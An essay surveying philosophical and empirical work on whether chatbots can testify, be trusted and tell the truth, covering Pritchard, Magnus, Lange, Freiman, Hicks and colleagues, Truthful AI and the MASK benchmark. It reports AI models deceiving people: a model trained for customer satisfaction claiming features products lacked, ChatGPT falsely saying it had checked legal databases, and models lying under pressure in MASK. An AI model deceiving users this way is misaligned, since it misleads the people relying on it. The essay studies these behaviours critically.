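A lottery illustrates the third premise. Someone who believes a ticket has lost purely because the odds are so long is almost certainly right. Pritchard says this person still doesn't know it, because only a few balls would have to fall differently for the ticket to win. On his view, someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, even if the newspaper is more likely to be wrong than the first person. This would be the case if the ticket had one chance in ten million of winning and the newspaper misprinted one result in a million.

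The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Pritchard supports it by arguing that hallucinations reveal "epistemic indifference", a term from Johan Fredrikzon. On this view, a generative AI system is trying neither to get things right, as a mistaken human expert is, nor to get them wrong, as a liar is. Pritchard points out that such a system usually retracts a false statement as soon as a user objects. Pritchard also notes that AI can describe one image correctly and fail on another that looks identical to a person, but the study cited for this dates from 2019, before today's chatbots.

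Indifference to the truth does not by itself make a source unsafe, since people learn the temperature from thermometers, which have no concern for the truth. A quick retraction is weak evidence too, because a confused but sincere person may also back down when challenged. The stronger evidence is that false answers turn up in surprising places. But how easily they arise surely depends on the question, so the generality problem returns. A system might be safe on capital cities but unsafe on parking rules in small towns, and a single verdict on generative AI hides that difference.

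Pritchard's conclusion is also narrower than the title suggests, because it covers only people whose sole reason for a belief is an AI's answer. Someone who checks the answer can still gain knowledge, because the check works like the second parachute. Mathematicians can likewise gain knowledge from a proof an AI found once a proof checker has confirmed it.

### Magnus's five ways of judging a source

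Checking everything would remove much of the point of asking, so people look for quicker signs that a source is good. Magnus describes five signs people use to judge unfamiliar websites and argues that none of them works well for chatbots.

The first reason to believe a source is its authority, which is why people believe an established encyclopaedia more readily than an anonymous post. Magnus says a chatbot cannot be an authority, because it has a model of how people write and no separate model of the world they write about. A possible counterexample is Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on records of the board game Othello. Researchers found good evidence that it represented the state of the board internally, and so modelled something beyond the notation it had learned from. Magnus replies that a general chatbot has also learned from essays on Shakespeare's *Othello* and much else,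 any of which can influence its move. This shows that a general chatbot may be unreliable at Othello, but not that it represents only text.

Readers also use style to judge whether to believe a text. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so fluency is a fair sign of a person's knowledge. It isn't a reliable sign with language models, because they can write in an expert's style whether or not the content is true.

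The plausibility of the content is a better guide, but Magnus thinks it helps only in rejecting answers. When he asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, it once named the thesis's originators as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can reject that answer without knowing any philosophy, because two of the three names don't match those in the thesis's title. But a plausible answer gives little reason for belief, because the chatbot may word a guess the same way as a well-supported claim.

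People also test a source on what they already know and then trust it on the rest. (Magnus calls this calibration, but it doesn't involve stated confidence.) The test works with human experts because their knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the questioner's does. But ChatGPT could give a good account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic, and then a wrong one of the related but obscure thesis. A user who tries the tool with the 98% and 58% truth rates on 20 common questions has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no mistakes, and may then trust it on rare questions, which it gets right little more than half the time.

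Finally, people compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking the same chatbot again, or asking another one, is hardly better than asking once. In 2023, a lawyer who had found court cases through ChatGPT asked it whether they were real. It replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, but it had no access to those databases, and the cases did not exist. Repeating a question can expose random errors but not constant ones, as with the biased kitchen scale. Comparing the answer with a traditional source would help, but Magnus questions why anyone would then consult the chatbot at all.

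### When truth rates rise

Magnus's example of the obscure thesis comes from ChatGPT 3.5 as it was through 2023, and language models have become far more accurate since. According to BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), AI systems alone can now outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. Many chatbots also search the web, so they can look for the few papers that use an obscure label and link to their sources. This is a good answer to Magnus's question about why anyone would start with a chatbot, because finding a source often takes longer than reading it.

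For a user who can't tell which class a question belongs to, a tool's truth rate in its worst class matters more than its overall rate. Suppose the maker of the tool in the example raises its truth rate on common questions from 98% to 100% and leaves the rate on rare ones at 58%. The overall rate rises from 94% to 95.8%, but the tool is no more reliable on rare questions, and a user who tests it on common ones will see no mistakes and so have even less warning before asking a rare one. If the maker also raises the rate on rare questions to 98%, the user no longer needs to know which kind of question it is.

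Some of Magnus's signs may become less useful as models improve. A more accurate model probably makes fewer absurd mistakes, so its remaining errors are harder to catch by judging plausibility. Users still cannot tell true answers from false ones by their style. But if a model is right 99.9% of the time even on rare questions, users have a good reason to believe it without relying on any of the five signs. This is consistent with Magnus's argument, although someone would have to measure the model's accuracy and keep measuring it as the model changed.

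Pritchard's argument is harder to test in this way, because it already grants a high truth rate. Its conclusion would change only if the system erred less easily. Researchers could ask the same question many times in slightly different words and check whether the answer stays correct. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 93% as Australia's capital and the software picks at random, a correct answer resembles a losing lottery ticket, since a different random number would have produced Sydney.

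But it is unclear what Pritchard should say if the model assigns "Canberra" a probability of 99.9999999%. In the lottery, long odds against winning are not enough to know that a ticket has lost. Yet a stray electrical fault could make a calculator show the wrong digit, and nobody concludes that calculators never give knowledge. To apply the argument to a very accurate model, Pritchard needs to explain whether its rare errors are more like a winning ticket or the electrical fault. Pritchard does allow that developers could make AI a trustworthy source by fixing whatever makes it unsafe.

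### How much weight to give an output

Even when a tool deserves belief, its users may have evidence of their own, such as a doctor's impression of a patient. According to the preemption view, an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski developed this view from an idea of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, as *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) formulates a version for AI systems that are better placed than their users in some field, but argues against it.

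The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions correctly 94% of the time, a user working alone is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 questions they will disagree about 324 times, and the tool will be right in 282 of those cases. If the user keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she will get 820 questions right, compared with 940 if she always follows the tool.

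On the total evidence view, which Lange defends, the tool's output is one reason among others, though often a very strong one. In the same example, the tool's answer is right about 97% of the time when the user agrees with it and 87% of the time when she disagrees. She should follow the tool either way, but with less confidence when it contradicts her. If she ignored her own reasons, she would be 94% confident in both cases and would miss that the tool is more likely to be wrong when she disagrees with it.

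She can also use her own knowledge to decide when not to follow the tool. Suppose its truth rate is 98% on common questions and 58% on rare ones, as before, while hers is 70% on both. If she can recognise the rare questions and answers those herself, she gets 952 of 1,000 right, compared with 940 if she always defers to the tool.

Lange tells users to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

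- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise users should defer to the system. In practice this is closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests, since the user mostly follows the system and steps in when something looks wrong. Its success depends on users recognizing when to step in. An article in BMJ Digital Health & AI reports that AI alone can outperform people who have AI, which is a reason to doubt that users always will. The article adds that such studies isolate complex reasoning and don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. A rule that works for an ideal user may still do worse than simple deference for a real one.

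Lange's better argument is about the long-term effects of deference. Doctors who always accept an AI's diagnosis may lose the skill to notice when it goes wrong. Even if deference gives the best answer to each question today, a hospital needs some people who still form their own judgements, or nobody there will recognise a domain mismatch or a recurring error. Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, and names narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation among those that come close.

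### Whether AI resembles an expert

Patients reasonably believe doctors whose reasoning they could not follow. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), listed on PhilPeople, the philosopher É. Boisseau rejects the analogy between this trust and trust in opaque AI systems. Boisseau particularly disputes the idea that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" and therefore deserve the same blind trust from laypeople.

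Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and they argue that Boisseau's objections to this fail. This helps explain how an AI system could deserve deference even if *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) is right that genuine expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack. A patient who wants a correct diagnosis may care more about how often the system's diagnoses are correct than about whether it understands them.

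Majszak and Sartori also suggest that AI may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. By contrast, Duede had argued that neither people's grounds for relying on instruments nor their grounds for relying on experts account for belief in the reliability of deep learning, the method behind language models.

The analogy is weakest where it treats trust in doctors as blind. A doctor's reasoning may be opaque to a patient, but other doctors can question it, and a medical board can revoke the doctor's licence. Patients rely on these checks even if they never think about them. When nobody can follow an AI system's reasoning in the same way, trust in it has to depend more on independent testing, which needs to cover rare cases as well as common ones.

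## Whether a machine can tell the truth or only display a result

A father reads 38.2°C on a thermometer and infers that his daughter has a fever. A friend then tells him that the clinic is open, and he takes her word for it. The thermometer is an instrument, a device whose output people read as a sign of some state of the world. The friend's statement is testimony, which she offers as true and others may believe because she said it. A chatbot is hard to classify because it is a machine like the thermometer but produces sentences like the friend's.

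Whether a chatbot counts as a speaker or an instrument affects what its users need before they believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trusting a speaker's word as crediting the speaker with authority, assuming that he or she is better placed to settle the matter. Ganapini (2021) explains in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots (Research Summary)* that, on some theories, a listener needs no positive reason to trust a speaker unless something counts against the speaker. The listener can also blame the speaker if the statement turns out to be false. Someone who reads a watch always needs some reason to think it works, and cannot strictly blame it for being wrong. Users may perhaps start by believing chatbots if these count as speakers, but they need evidence first if chatbots are instruments.

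### Belief, intention and responsibility

Speakers are supposed to differ from instruments in three ways. A speaker normally believes what she says, intends to inform her listener, and is responsible for having said it. A thermometer has no beliefs, intentions or responsibilities. It only displays a number, which the person reading it has to turn into a statement.

A speaking clock, which plays the time in a recorded voice over the telephone, produces statements. According to Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls such automated messages "fake testimony". Yet Fricker accepts that a traveller who learns that an airport announcement is automated still has good reason to believe it, because it relays something that is known. Freiman and Miller ask who knows it. Engineers may know that a speaking clock is accurate, but nobody has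 to be thinking that it is 10:42 when the clock plays those words.

*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) gives the example of a driver who hears from a satnav that road 31 is closed. The software may have put this sentence together from traffic data without any person having thought it. If the road is open, the driver can blame the mapping company or whoever recorded the closure, but there is no point in blaming the satnav, even though it produced the false statement.

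A chatbot can also defend its answer, revise it and apologise, so it looks much more like a speaker. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) describes a common view that sincere assertion requires a belief and an intention to communicate it, which would mean that chatbots cannot sincerely assert anything, but adds that not everyone is convinced. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that present AI systems have no real mental states but acknowledges that some philosophers are more optimistic.

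Bernard Williams, whose account of truthfulness requires sincerity, gave a reason in 1973 to doubt that a machine can tell the truth. He described a machine whose printed output follows directly from its internal state. If the two don't match, the machine has broken down rather than been insincere, because nobody gave it a way to hold one thing true and state another. Williams thought that asserting something involves deciding whether to say what one believes. His description fits a speaking clock well but a language model less well, because a model's statements can differ from its internal estimates of what is true even when nothing has broken. Researchers can test whether the two match.

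### Lackey's schoolteacher

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a creationist schoolteacher who believes the theory of evolution is false but teaches it accurately, because she considers it her duty to teach what the evidence supports. Her pupils believe her. Lackey argues that they come to know things about evolution that the teacher does not know, since nobody can know what they do not believe.

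The teacher is not honest in the strict sense, because she states things she doesn't believe. But her pupils learn as much as they would from a sincere colleague who taught the same lesson, because they need the lesson to follow the evidence, and her sense of duty ensures that it does. The sincerity of the biologists who reported the evidence still matters, because if they had made it up, a dutiful teacher would have passed on their fabrications.

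Fricker, by contrast, thinks that people gain knowledge from testimony because the speaker knows the matter, and that reliability is not enough. *Reliability and knowledge in the epistemology of testimony* raises problems for this view. Fricker could perhaps reply that the pupils really learn from the biologists and the teacher only relays the biologists' knowledge, but a machine could relay it too.

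Lackey does not extend her conclusion to machines. She holds that only persons testify, because only they have intentions, desires and motives. But intending to inform someone doesn't seem necessary either. An eavesdropper can learn from a conversation meant for others, and readers can learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death. According to *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), an enthusiast for language models could reply that a speaker's mental states may make no difference to how listeners get knowledge from what they hear. If an airport employee and a computer make the same announcement over the same loudspeaker, passengers learn the same thing from both.

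### Goldberg's difference in kind

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that relying on a speaker still differs in kind from relying on a mechanism such as a clock. On his view, the process that produces a listener's belief includes the speaker's thinking. Suppose Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open. Sam's belief is better justified if she has just walked past it than if she has carelessly mixed up the days, even though he hears the same words. Penny's thinking counts because people can assess it as rational or careless.

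A thermometer can't be careless. For Goldberg, it is part of the environment in which Sam forms his belief, so the belief is only as good as Sam's own grounds for relying on the thermometer, such as its past performance or the manufacturer's reputation. His view is more demanding than process reliabilism, which requires no such grounds.

According to Freiman and Miller, Goldberg has since softened his position and now accepts that the standards that makers follow give users legitimate expectations of an instrument. But he still holds that only psychological processes can pass justification on to someone else, and that the processes inside an instrument are merely causal. Freiman and Miller object that this assumes the point in dispute, that a source without a psychology cannot testify.

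Goldberg could reply that Penny vouches for the particular claim that the clinic is open, while the thermometer's makers vouch for the thermometer in general and nobody vouches for the reading of 38.2°C. Freiman and Miller answer with a story about a constable on patrol who wants to know how his wife is. His question passes from a paperboy to a woman on a balcony, then to a neighbour, then to his wife, who shouts that she is fine, and her answer comes back along the same chain. The people in between vouch only for passing the message on correctly, yet the constable learns from what the paperboy tells him.

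The story shows that a person can testify without vouching for the content, but the constable's wife did vouch for it. There may be nobody who vouches for the output of a speaking clock or satnav, or of a chatbot that combines words from many documents into a claim that none of their authors made.

The philosopher Billy Wheeler attacks Goldberg's argument with a different story. Jim steals a diamond and Jill buys it from him without asking questions. Both do wrong, but Jim is guilty of theft and Jill of dealing in stolen goods, so Jim's guilt does not pass to her. Wheeler argues that the standards for speaking well are likewise separate from the standards for believing well, so a source exempt from the standards for speaking could still supply justified beliefs. But even an innocent buyer generally doesn't own a stolen diamond, so what Jill gets depends on how Jim got it. Goldberg could argue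 that whether a hearer gets a justified belief also depends on how the source got it.

### Wheeler's robots

*Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots* (Wheeler, 2020) starts from reliabilism. Watches and friends can both lead people to true beliefs most of the time, so something other than reliability must separate instruments from testifiers. Wheeler proposes that only testifiers can deceive. On this view, some robots can testify because engineers can design them to deceive.

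The reason for making deception the mark of a testifier is that members of a community who pool knowledge sometimes need to hold it back, as scientists do when racing to publish first. Listeners can trust a source that they know could deceive them, whereas they can only rely on a watch. Wheeler discusses experiments in which people played games with robots and treated the deceptive ones like human players.

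But how people treat a machine is weak evidence of what it is. Freiman and Miller mention an 86-year-old woman who put "please" and "thank you" in her Google searches because she assumed that someone at the company's headquarters was handling them, but her politeness did not make the search engine a speaker.

The ability to deceive also needs careful definition. Car makers design speedometers to show more than the true speed, for safety and liability reasons, but nobody would call a speedometer a testifier. Wheeler can exclude it by requiring that the machine deceive or withhold information according to the situation, since a speedometer's bias is the same for every reader. Freiman and Miller think this requirement excludes too much, because a simple airport announcement system cannot be insincere, yet it does the same job as an employee with a microphone. They count both as making assertions,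 though they call the machine's output "quasi-testimony".

### A third category, or the user's choice

Freiman thinks that neither traditional category fits a chatbot. Theories of instruments allow for a source that isn't human, but they deal with signs such as a pointer on a dial. Theories of testimony deal with sentences, but they assume a human speaker who has intentions, can bear responsibility and can be an object of trust. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, "AI-testimony", with three main conditions:

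- The output states something, or lets the user infer a statement.
- An AI system generates the content and software delivers it, with no other person directly involved.
- Receiving the output feels similar to receiving a statement from a person.

A chatbot's answer counts as machine testimony, though any questions about intention, responsibility and trust are for the people and institutions behind the system. A defibrillator's recorded instruction to attach the pads does not count, because a person composed the sentence. A text message from the user's brother is still the brother's testimony when a phone reads it aloud.

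This describes the new kind of source, but it doesn't tell users when to believe it. Bell makes a similar complaint about revising old concepts or inventing new ones for AI, and suggests modelling AI systems as if they were human testifiers. Philosophers could then reuse existing work on problems such as choosing between experts who disagree. The method depends on noticing where the comparison fails. Someone who treats a chatbot like a human expert may take its fluency as evidence of knowledge, but fluency is one of the signs that no longer works.

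Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, classifies beliefs by what the user does with the output. A user who believes exactly what a source states treats it as a testifier, while one who works out something else from the output treats it as an instrument. In Iizuka's example, someone who has deliberately set their clock ten minutes fast sees 1:55 and concludes that it is about 1:45.

People can treat a speaker in the same way. Iizuka imagines an alien who speaks ordinary English but sees every colour reversed, and so reports that the sky is yellow. A researcher who knows about the reversal can infer from this that the sky is blue. A source used this way can be wrong, as long as its errors follow a stable pattern. Iizuka found some of these patterns when using ChatGPT to translate philosophy into Japanese. It often translated "defeat", a technical term in the theory of knowledge,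 as a word for losing a contest, and a translator who knew this could substitute the correct term.

This explains how the same chatbot can be an instrument for a translator and a testifier for a tourist. Treating a person as a mere instrument can be disrespectful, but users can ask a chatbot the same question fifty times to test it and share what they find. But this approach works only for errors that people can learn to predict. When a chatbot invents a court case, readers have no rule for working out the real one.

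Users who take answers at face value can still reject some of them. In Iizuka's example, a chatbot is right 60% of the time and its user correctly judges whether an answer is true 90% of the time. Out of 100 answers, the user accepts 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones, so about 93% of the resulting beliefs are true. But the chatbot's truth rate matters little to a user that perceptive. If the user judges only 60% of answers correctly, the figure drops to about 69%. Iizuka accepts that nobody yet knows how well people can filter a chatbot's answers, and that unconsciously treating the chatbot as a person may make them worse at it.

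### Whether ChatGPT's output is bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit, a term they take from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced with indifference to the truth. Unlike a liar, who has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, a student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound knowledgeable does not care whether what he says is true.

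Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Hard bullshit involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, whereas soft bullshit requires only indifference to the truth. Their main argument is that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit:

1. A statement is bullshit if whoever or whatever produces it is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. Developers designed ChatGPT to produce text that resembles human writing, not to convey truths.
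3. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they follow its design, so it aims to be convincing rather than accurate.
4. ChatGPT is therefore indifferent to the truth, and its output is bullshit even when it is true.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a system which normally perceives the world has misperceived it. ChatGPT perceives nothing, and it generates false sentences by the same process as true ones.

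*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept does not apply to something that isn't an agent. A student who is indifferent to the truth could care about it but doesn't, whereas a program without a mind can't fail in this way. Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that a rock has no concern for truth either, but answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like statements.

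A speaking clock has no intentions, so it does not intend to convey truths, and by the reasoning Hicks and colleagues apply to ChatGPT, its correct announcements would be bullshit. They could reply that engineers designed the clock to give the right time. But then a lack of intentions is not enough to make an output bullshit, and the argument depends entirely on the claim about what ChatGPT's developers designed it to do. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, also argues that the critique has implausible implications, and takes its failure as a reason to ask what function language models have.

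The claim about design is most plausible for the first stage of training, which rewards a model for predicting text. Hicks and colleagues grant that this may make its output more accurate than chance, since people write true sentences fairly often. But developers then train the model further, and some of that training rewards truth. For example, they can reward correct answers to math problems, and the people who rate a model's answers can mark down errors they notice. *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism* calls generative AI "accuracy-driven" and argues that critics who use the word "bullshit" confuse it with human intent.

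*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human ratings rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. This goes too far, because a rater who knows the true answer may well prefer it. The argument is stronger where raters can't tell whether an answer is true, since they will then reward whatever pleases them.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested what happens when training rewards user satisfaction. They set up 3,600 scenarios in a simulated shop, where a language model helped a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature. The researchers told the model that the cheapest product had the feature in a third of the scenarios, told it that the product lacked the feature in another third, and gave it no information about the feature in the rest. They compared Llama-3-8b, a small model, before and after this training.

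| What the model was told | Claimed the feature was present, before training | Claimed the feature was present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Across all the scenarios, the share of the model's claims that matched its information fell from about 71% to 44%. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. They concluded that the training had made the model less likely to report the truth, without making it much worse at identifying the truth.

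This supports *The Polite Liar*'s warning about satisfaction but counts against the idea that all language models are equally indifferent to truth. Before this training, the model's claims matched its information fairly well. Indifference seems to come in degrees and depend on what developers reward, so a result from one small model and one kind of reward does not apply to every chatbot. The philosopher Sarah Fisher argues that language models can bullshit, which is a weaker claim than that they always do.

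Even if "bullshit" is the right word for a machine's output, that doesn't settle whether people can learn from it. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, imagines a friend who always claims to have slept less than he did. If he lies that he slept three hours, a listener who knows his habit can conclude that he slept longer, but the listener learns nothing about his sleep if he picks the number without any idea how long he slept. Landes thinks bullshit is useful only when people can check the matter for themselves, as when someone bluffs about a painting and a companion looks again and sees that the remark is right.

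The comparison with the friend is too pessimistic about language models. The number he gives is unrelated to how long he slept, but a model's answers can be true far more often than they would be by chance, even if the model, like a thermometer, has no concern for the truth.

### The sincerity of the makers

Hicks and colleagues suggest more tentatively that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit, because its designers made it seem like a conversational partner with beliefs and aims. Even if the program has no intentions, they think someone involved is trying to mislead the audience about what it is. In that case, the question of sincerity is about the people behind the program.

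The column in Communications of the ACM also locates a machine's sincerity in its builders. It proposes judging that sincerity by whether they have kept their word about the machine's functions, have been open about how they developed it, and have satisfied customers. It finds no similar test for care, because machines cannot care about anyone.

This works well for the recorded message that tells a caller, "Your call is third in line." An engineer told Freiman and Miller that designers may choose a number they think will keep callers waiting, rather than give the caller's real place. If they do, the machine works as designed, and the people who chose the false number are insincere. The philosopher Philip Nickel argues that the machine's speech is insincere in such a case, but even on his account the insincerity comes from a designer's decision.

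A chatbot's makers usually don't choose its individual answers. They can promise that it is right 94% of the time on a stated class of questions, and keep that promise even when it gives a user a wrong answer. The user has been told something false, but nobody has lied. Makers can also be sincere but wrong, as Xerox may have been about its scanners, so they need to check carefully how their tool behaves as well as report it honestly.

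It can also be hard to say whose statement an output is. One company may train a model, another may build a product with it, and a third may supply the documents it searches. Freiman calls this a problem of "many hands" and leaves open how to divide responsibility. Courts face a related problem when they decide whether a computer's output is hearsay, which depends on whether it is a person's statement.

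Customer satisfaction is poor evidence that the builders have kept their promises. In the simulated shop, training the model for customer satisfaction taught it to claim features that products did not have, and a customer may be pleased with such an answer until the product arrives. A better test would compare what the builders promised with how often the tool correctly answers the questions customers actually ask.

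## Truthfulness and honesty as standards a machine can be tested against

Customers can hold a chatbot's makers to a promise only if both sides agree on what to measure. A tester can check whether the chatbot's statements are true, which requires knowing the facts, or whether they are honest, meaning that they match what the chatbot believes. Checking honesty requires a way to find out what a machine believes, if it believes anything.

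### Judging a system by what it says

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend checking whether an AI system's statements are true. They call a system truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods, regardless of what it believes or why it made the statement. This definition leaves out the sincerity that Williams required of truthful people, and comes close to requiring that a high proportion of a system's statements be true. They would also like AI systems to be clear, to know their limits and never to mislead people with true statements, but they think this broader standard is too vague to enforce. Their narrower standard almost always lets a system stay silent.

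They define three properties in terms of any statement S:

- A system is truthful if S is true whenever the system states S.
- A system is honest if it believes S whenever it states S.
- A system is undeluded if S is true whenever the system believes S.

If a system is honest, so that it states only what it believes, and all its beliefs are true, then it is truthful. But a system can state truths without being honest, like Lackey's schoolteacher, who teaches biology she doesn't believe. A system that never says anything counts as both truthful and honest, so testers also have to check that it answers questions.

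Nobody can build a system that never makes mistakes, and evaluators don't always know the truth themselves. Evans and colleagues therefore propose a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods". A statement is a negligent falsehood if it was unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. For example, it would be a negligent falsehood for a chatbot that can search the web to tell a traveller that a museum opens on Mondays when the museum's website lists it as closed. If the chatbot repeats outdated opening hours from the website, its statement is false but not negligent.

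Whether a statement is unacceptable depends partly on how confident it sounds. A claim that is 60% likely to be true can be negligent if the chatbot presents it as certain. The standard also rises over time, because evaluators compare each system with what AI can do at the time. A mistake that was excusable in 2021, when GPT-3 was a leading model, may be negligent in 2026.

Negligence is easier to assess than lying. Proving that a person lied requires showing what they believed and intended. Evans and colleagues redefine an AI "lie" as a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. The model in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop that learned to claim features that products lacked comes close to meeting this definition. To assess negligence, evaluators need to know what information the system had and what comparable systems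 could have worked out from it. They don't have to show how a statement was selected, or trace the harm it did, which would be difficult when victims don't know they were deceived.

Evans and colleagues think requiring only honesty would leave loopholes. A developer who wanted a lying product could build one so hard to interpret that nobody could identify its beliefs. A system made of many parts could also pass along a falsehood without any part contradicting its own beliefs, as when a company spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false. If training rewards both honesty and a particular falsehood, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion".

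### Who would decide what is true

The proposal needs certification bodies to test systems before release and approve those that meet the standard, and adjudication bodies to rule on statements that people report afterwards. The evaluators could be a small group of experts, a large decentralised group like Wikipedia's editors, or people working with AI systems. If they found a negligent falsehood, they could hold the developer responsible for building a careless system, or the user responsible for instructing it to mislead people.

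For the many questions that have no agreed answer, the evaluators would penalise overconfidence rather than pick a side. Economists still dispute how minimum wages affect employment, so a chatbot could say that they do not seem to reduce it much and that many people disagree, but it couldn't state flatly that they have no effect. It could even suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues admit that this could fill answers with irritating caveats, though they expect users to prefer systems that avoid excessive ones.

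Users could do some of the checking themselves. Someone who suspects that a chatbot is misleading them with carefully chosen truths could ask, "Would independent auditors judge that you misled me in this conversation?" If those auditors have published enough rulings, the question has a clear answer, and a false reply would be a negligent falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this "truthfulness amplification". However, people who have been misled often don't think to ask.

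The main objection, which Evans and colleagues raise themselves, is that political interests could take control of the evaluators who certify truth. A government could then use them for censorship or propaganda. Even honest evaluators could entrench their own mistakes, because systems that had to agree with the evaluators would stop producing arguments against them. Sixteenth-century evaluators, for example, might well have certified a system that treated fevers with leeches.

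Evans and colleagues reply that the rules should target egregious falsehoods and leave room for reasonable disagreement. Evaluators should publish much of their reasoning, treat many rulings as provisional and avoid relying heavily on precedent. The rules would apply only to AI systems, not to what people say. Decentralised evaluators might also be harder to capture, since no small group would control them.

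These safeguards would work better for some questions than for others. A prediction market, where people bet on future events, can settle a question about next month's inflation, but not easily one about what causes inequality, because no event would decide the bets. Wikipedia is decentralised too, and still attracts complaints of political bias. Several competing evaluators would protect the public from depending on one captured body, but they would also increase the chance that at least one is captured, and people might choose the evaluator that shares their politics.

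Allowing systems to make cautious claims offers limited protection, because the evaluators decide how much caution is enough. A captured evaluation body could declare every unwelcome claim overconfident. But most questions people ask are not political, and a body that is biased about immigration may still judge drug doses correctly. Outsiders could count its errors on questions with known answers. The danger is greatest on questions where nobody can check its rulings, especially if people trust a certified system they would otherwise have doubted.

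Evaluators also need to understand a subject at least as well as the systems they judge. This was a distant problem in 2021, but AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A proof checker can confirm those proofs, but there is no comparable program for claims about minimum wages.

### A legal duty on providers

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, want to create a legal duty for the companies that provide language models. They are concerned about "careless speech", meaning plausible, helpful and confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. They argue that such answers gradually damage science, education and a democratic society's shared stock of facts.

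Existing European law deals poorly with this harm. Defamation law protects reputation and data protection law protects privacy, but a slightly wrong summary of a historical event may harm no particular person. Wachter and colleagues found few explicit duties to tell the truth in EU law, and these are often vague and mostly bind particular professions, sectors or state institutions. Companies advertise chatbots as assistants that supply answers, while warning in small notices that the answers may be wrong.

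Wachter and colleagues found their most promising precedent in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Google's staff had not written the suggestions, just as a language model's provider does not write its output. Wachter and colleagues also looked for a legal duty in laws on products and online platforms, including a proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission abandoned in 2025. They conclude that a new duty is needed, which would require providers to reduce careless speech, align their models with the truth through open and democratic processes, and draw on a wider and more representative range of sources.

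This duty would cover different falsehoods from those *Truthful AI* starts with, which are severe and which any well-informed person would recognise. Wachter and colleagues think subtle errors and oversimplifications are more dangerous than obvious hallucinations, because they can convince experts as well as everyone else. They may be right about which errors do more damage in the long run. But reasonable judges are most likely to disagree about subtle errors, so enforcing the duty would require more contested rulings and give a captured regulator more opportunities to misuse its power. A duty to follow good procedures, such as testing on rare questions and correcting reported errors, would be easier to enforce than a duty to get every simplification right.

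### Testing honesty under pressure

Neither proposal tests honesty. A benchmark called MASK does, by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when nobody is pressing it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases for comparing systems. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, collected about 1,500 cases and tested each model as follows:

1. They start from a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%.
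2. They give the model a prompt, written by a person, that creates a reason to state something false. For example, it might ask for a press release on behalf of an official who wants the rate to look lower.
3. They ask the model about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict or the model doesn't know, they record "no belief".
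4. Another language model reads all the answers and extracts the value that each one commits to. A vague phrase such as "some people say" doesn't count as a commitment.
5. They compare the statement made under pressure with the belief. If the two differ, they record a lie. Separately, they compare the belief with the known answer to measure accuracy.

The table shows how this works for the poverty rate, and what a narrow truthfulness test would find.

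| Answer to neutral questions | Statement under pressure | Lie in MASK? | Accurate belief? | States a falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | No | Yes | No |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4% | 4% | No | No | Yes |
| 4% | 11.4% | Yes | No | No |
| 11.4% | Gives no figure | No | Yes | No |

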